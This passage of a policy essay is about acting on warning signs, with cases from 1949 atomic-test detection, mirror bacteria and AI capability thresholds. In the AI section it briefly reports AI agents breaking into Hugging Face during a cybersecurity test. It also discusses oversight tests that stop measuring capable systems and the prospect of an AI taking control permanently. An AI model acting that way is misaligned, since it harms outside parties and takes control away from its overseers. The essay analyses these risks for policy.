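Whether 60% is good enough depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose onset would cost $100 billion if the government were unready, and has a 5% chance of ever happening. Waiting for the sign then adds $2 billion to the expected loss (5% × 40% × $100 billion), compared with having a response already in place. But waiting saves the cost of the response in the 95% of cases where the danger never comes, so it is better if the response costs more than about $2.1 billion. If the chance of onset is 50%, waiting is better only if the response costs more than $40 billion. False alarms would make waiting less attractive, because the government would sometimes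 pay for the response even though the danger never comes.

### Detecting the Soviet test of 1949

In April 1947, a week after joining the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss asked whether the United States could detect a Soviet atomic test. It could not, according to Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford (1996), in *Detecting the Soviet bomb Joe 1 in a rain barrel*. That September General Eisenhower gave the job to the Air Force but provided no money for it, as Northrup, who had been the programme's technical director, and Rock recalled in a 1966 article for the CIA's journal.

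Weather planes carried paper filters on regular flights over the North Pacific, and radioactivity above a set level triggered an alert. The first 111 alerts all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet test, a filter from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave 85 counts a minute. This was above the alert threshold of 50, which the Air Force had lowered from 100 only a month earlier. A second filter from the same plane gave 153, so the system would probably have detected the test under the old threshold too.

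Over the next two weeks, more flights collected over 500 radioactive samples, which several laboratories analysed. On 9 September the CIA's director gave President Truman a cautious report of unusual radioactivity that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Truman told the public about the explosion on 23 September.

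The Air Force could tolerate 111 false alarms because each one led only to more measurements. If every alert had started a mobilisation, officials would probably have stopped responding long before the 112th.

The network worked well, but it could not give warning of the first Soviet bomb because it was built to detect the explosion itself. The Bitterfeld calcium orders had been an earlier sign, but the analysts had explained them away. The test did give some warning of the larger attack that American planners feared. *NSC 68* forecast that the Soviets would have their 200th bomb in mid-1954, four years and nine months after Truman's announcement. The Finletter commission had allowed five years for building up the Air Force. If the government had waited for a Soviet test before ordering any aircraft, they would have been ready in September 1954, a few months too late by the *NSC 68* forecast.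 The delay might have done no harm, since Burr writes that the Soviets didn't begin producing deliverable bombs in quantity until 1953.

The United States almost stopped funding its detection network before it had found anything. The military research board cut the programme's first request, for $30 million, more than once. By 16 September 1949, while scientists were confirming the Soviet test, the board had ordered a halt to further spending, and its chairman had to be persuaded to reverse the order. Official estimates still gave 1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, so a working network seemed premature. Governments should not use a forecast to decide whether to fund the observations that could prove it wrong.

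### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune systems, and many of the organisms that prey on bacteria, recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread with few natural enemies and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

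In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror life. Some had spent years working towards it, according to Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, which two of the 38 wrote. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the scientists judged the capability to be at least a decade away because it needed major technical advances and a lot of money.

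That estimate is for how long a committed programme would take. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post, estimates a decade with a massive effort but decades on the present course, because the field is small and poorly funded. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult. It quotes Jack Szostak, one of the 38, saying "who knows?" about the timing if only a few parts are hard.

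In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimated that mirror life was 10 to 30 years away, the same range the scientists had used almost two years earlier. As with the "five years" of the 1940s, the predicted dates had moved later as time passed.

#### Where to stop

Waiting to act until the first mirror cell exists would not be safe. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a strategy in which RAND researchers argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They add that there are few reliable early signs, so adapting policy as evidence comes in would give little protection.

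Their objection is strongest against signs that appear late in development. Researchers must make a mirror cell's parts before they can make the cell, and they can stop at one of those steps. One possible stopping point is the mirror version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes a cell's proteins. Funders can also refuse to pay for work aimed at a whole mirror organism, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The RAND group itself considers secrecy infeasible in this field, which suggests that outsiders would notice some of the work, though perhaps not soon enough.

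An early stopping point leaves more time but interferes with more of the useful research. Mirror molecules, for example, could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving harder than that agreement suggests.

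Dissenters mostly question how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. It would be at a disadvantage because it could use fewer natural nutrients than ordinary bacteria can. British scientific advisers have pointed out that its reversed structure might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. Nobody can test either point on a complete mirror organism without making one. But these doubts are a weak argument for building a mirror cell, because researchers can develop mirror drugs without one.

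The response in 2025 and 2026 was mainly discussion and advice. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced that several of the 38 scientists were helping to plan meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025. The Russian-language report says that in 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of possibly catastrophic consequences, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. RAND's strategy, published that July, recommends that the United States start by working with other scientific powers, especially China. None of these groups can make binding rules.

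The decade is useful only if governments spend it reaching an agreement. If a determined programme could succeed by the end of 2034 and an effective international ban would take five years to agree, countries would have to start negotiating by the end of 2029, even if they had seen no warning signs by then.

### Capability thresholds for AI

Several AI developers have published rules that tie safeguards to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for each kind of risk it tracks, including cybersecurity. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

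OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*). Two days later it began releasing Astra but reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

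The step from High to Critical took about seven months. That may be long enough for a company to tighten its own controls, although the August pause suggests that some of the work had outpaced them. A government that started drafting a law only after the first High model appeared would probably not have finished by September.

Some of OpenAI's strongest responses followed incidents rather than thresholds. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The break-in came seven weeks before OpenAI called any model Critical, its highest threshold. This shows that a model can cause real trouble before its developer announces that it has crossed that threshold, though it doesn't prove that these agents had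 crossed it.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A pause can start almost immediately, so it is the obvious response when a sign gives little warning. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. But Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in a new policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

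A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival without delaying the danger. But if the leading companies are close together and all follow this rule, none of them will pause, and a close race is when they are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic halted some work, including higher-risk training, for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. So it can still choose to pause, but outsiders can't plan on it doing so.

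Competing companies could solve part of this problem by each promising to pause if the others do, with an outside body checking that they keep the promise. A legal requirement would be harder to drop than a company policy, but it takes longer to put in place.

### Missed signs and the "fire alarm" argument

A test can stop giving warnings when systems become too capable for it to measure, as has nearly happened with METR's measurements of task length. A system could then cross a threshold above the top of the test unnoticed. One remedy is to act when the developer can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This will produce more false alarms, so it suits safeguards that are cheap or easy to reverse.

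People can also change their minds about what a sign means once it appears. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that many people once proposed as signs that AGI was close, such as playing chess or Go, passing a Turing test (imitating a person in conversation), creating art and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of these, and few people took any of them as the signal. Some of these dismissals were reasonable. The first program to beat the world chess champion could only play chess, so chess turned out to be a poor sign. Unless people wrote down beforehand what they would conclude and do when a sign appeared, a planner can't easily tell whether they have learned something or are making excuses.

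Developers face the same difficulty when they judge their own models. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since helping with known weapons is different from helping to invent new ones. But a company that would have to accept burdensome restrictions if its model crossed the threshold is not the best judge of whether it has.

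The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no agreed alarm for AGI will sound. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *What's a fire alarm for?*, he points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Its real use is to let everybody know that everybody else knows about the fire, so that nobody feels foolish walking out. He cites an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two other people in the room ignored it.

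Experts disagree about which achievement would show that AGI was near, so no single event can serve as a fire alarm for AI. Yudkowsky concludes that people waiting for such an event will keep waiting until it is too late to do much.

One reply is that a useful alarm doesn't need everybody's agreement. The Air Force only had to agree on a threshold in counts per minute, and OpenAI restricted Astra without anyone settling whether AGI was near. People can also agree more easily on a sign for a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, than on one for AGI in general. And Truman's announcement in 1949 did make the result of a secret measurement public knowledge.

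These replies answer only part of the argument. Truman's announcement came after the test. The Hugging Face break-in got a stronger response than many test scores had, but it was closer to a small disaster than to an alarm, and people can learn from a small disaster only if it comes before a large one. A mirror bacterium, or an AI system that took control permanently, might cause a large disaster without a small one first. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most persuasive about measures that take years and need many people to agree, such as a treaty. A company can restrict a model on its own within days, so it needs a shared alarm much less.
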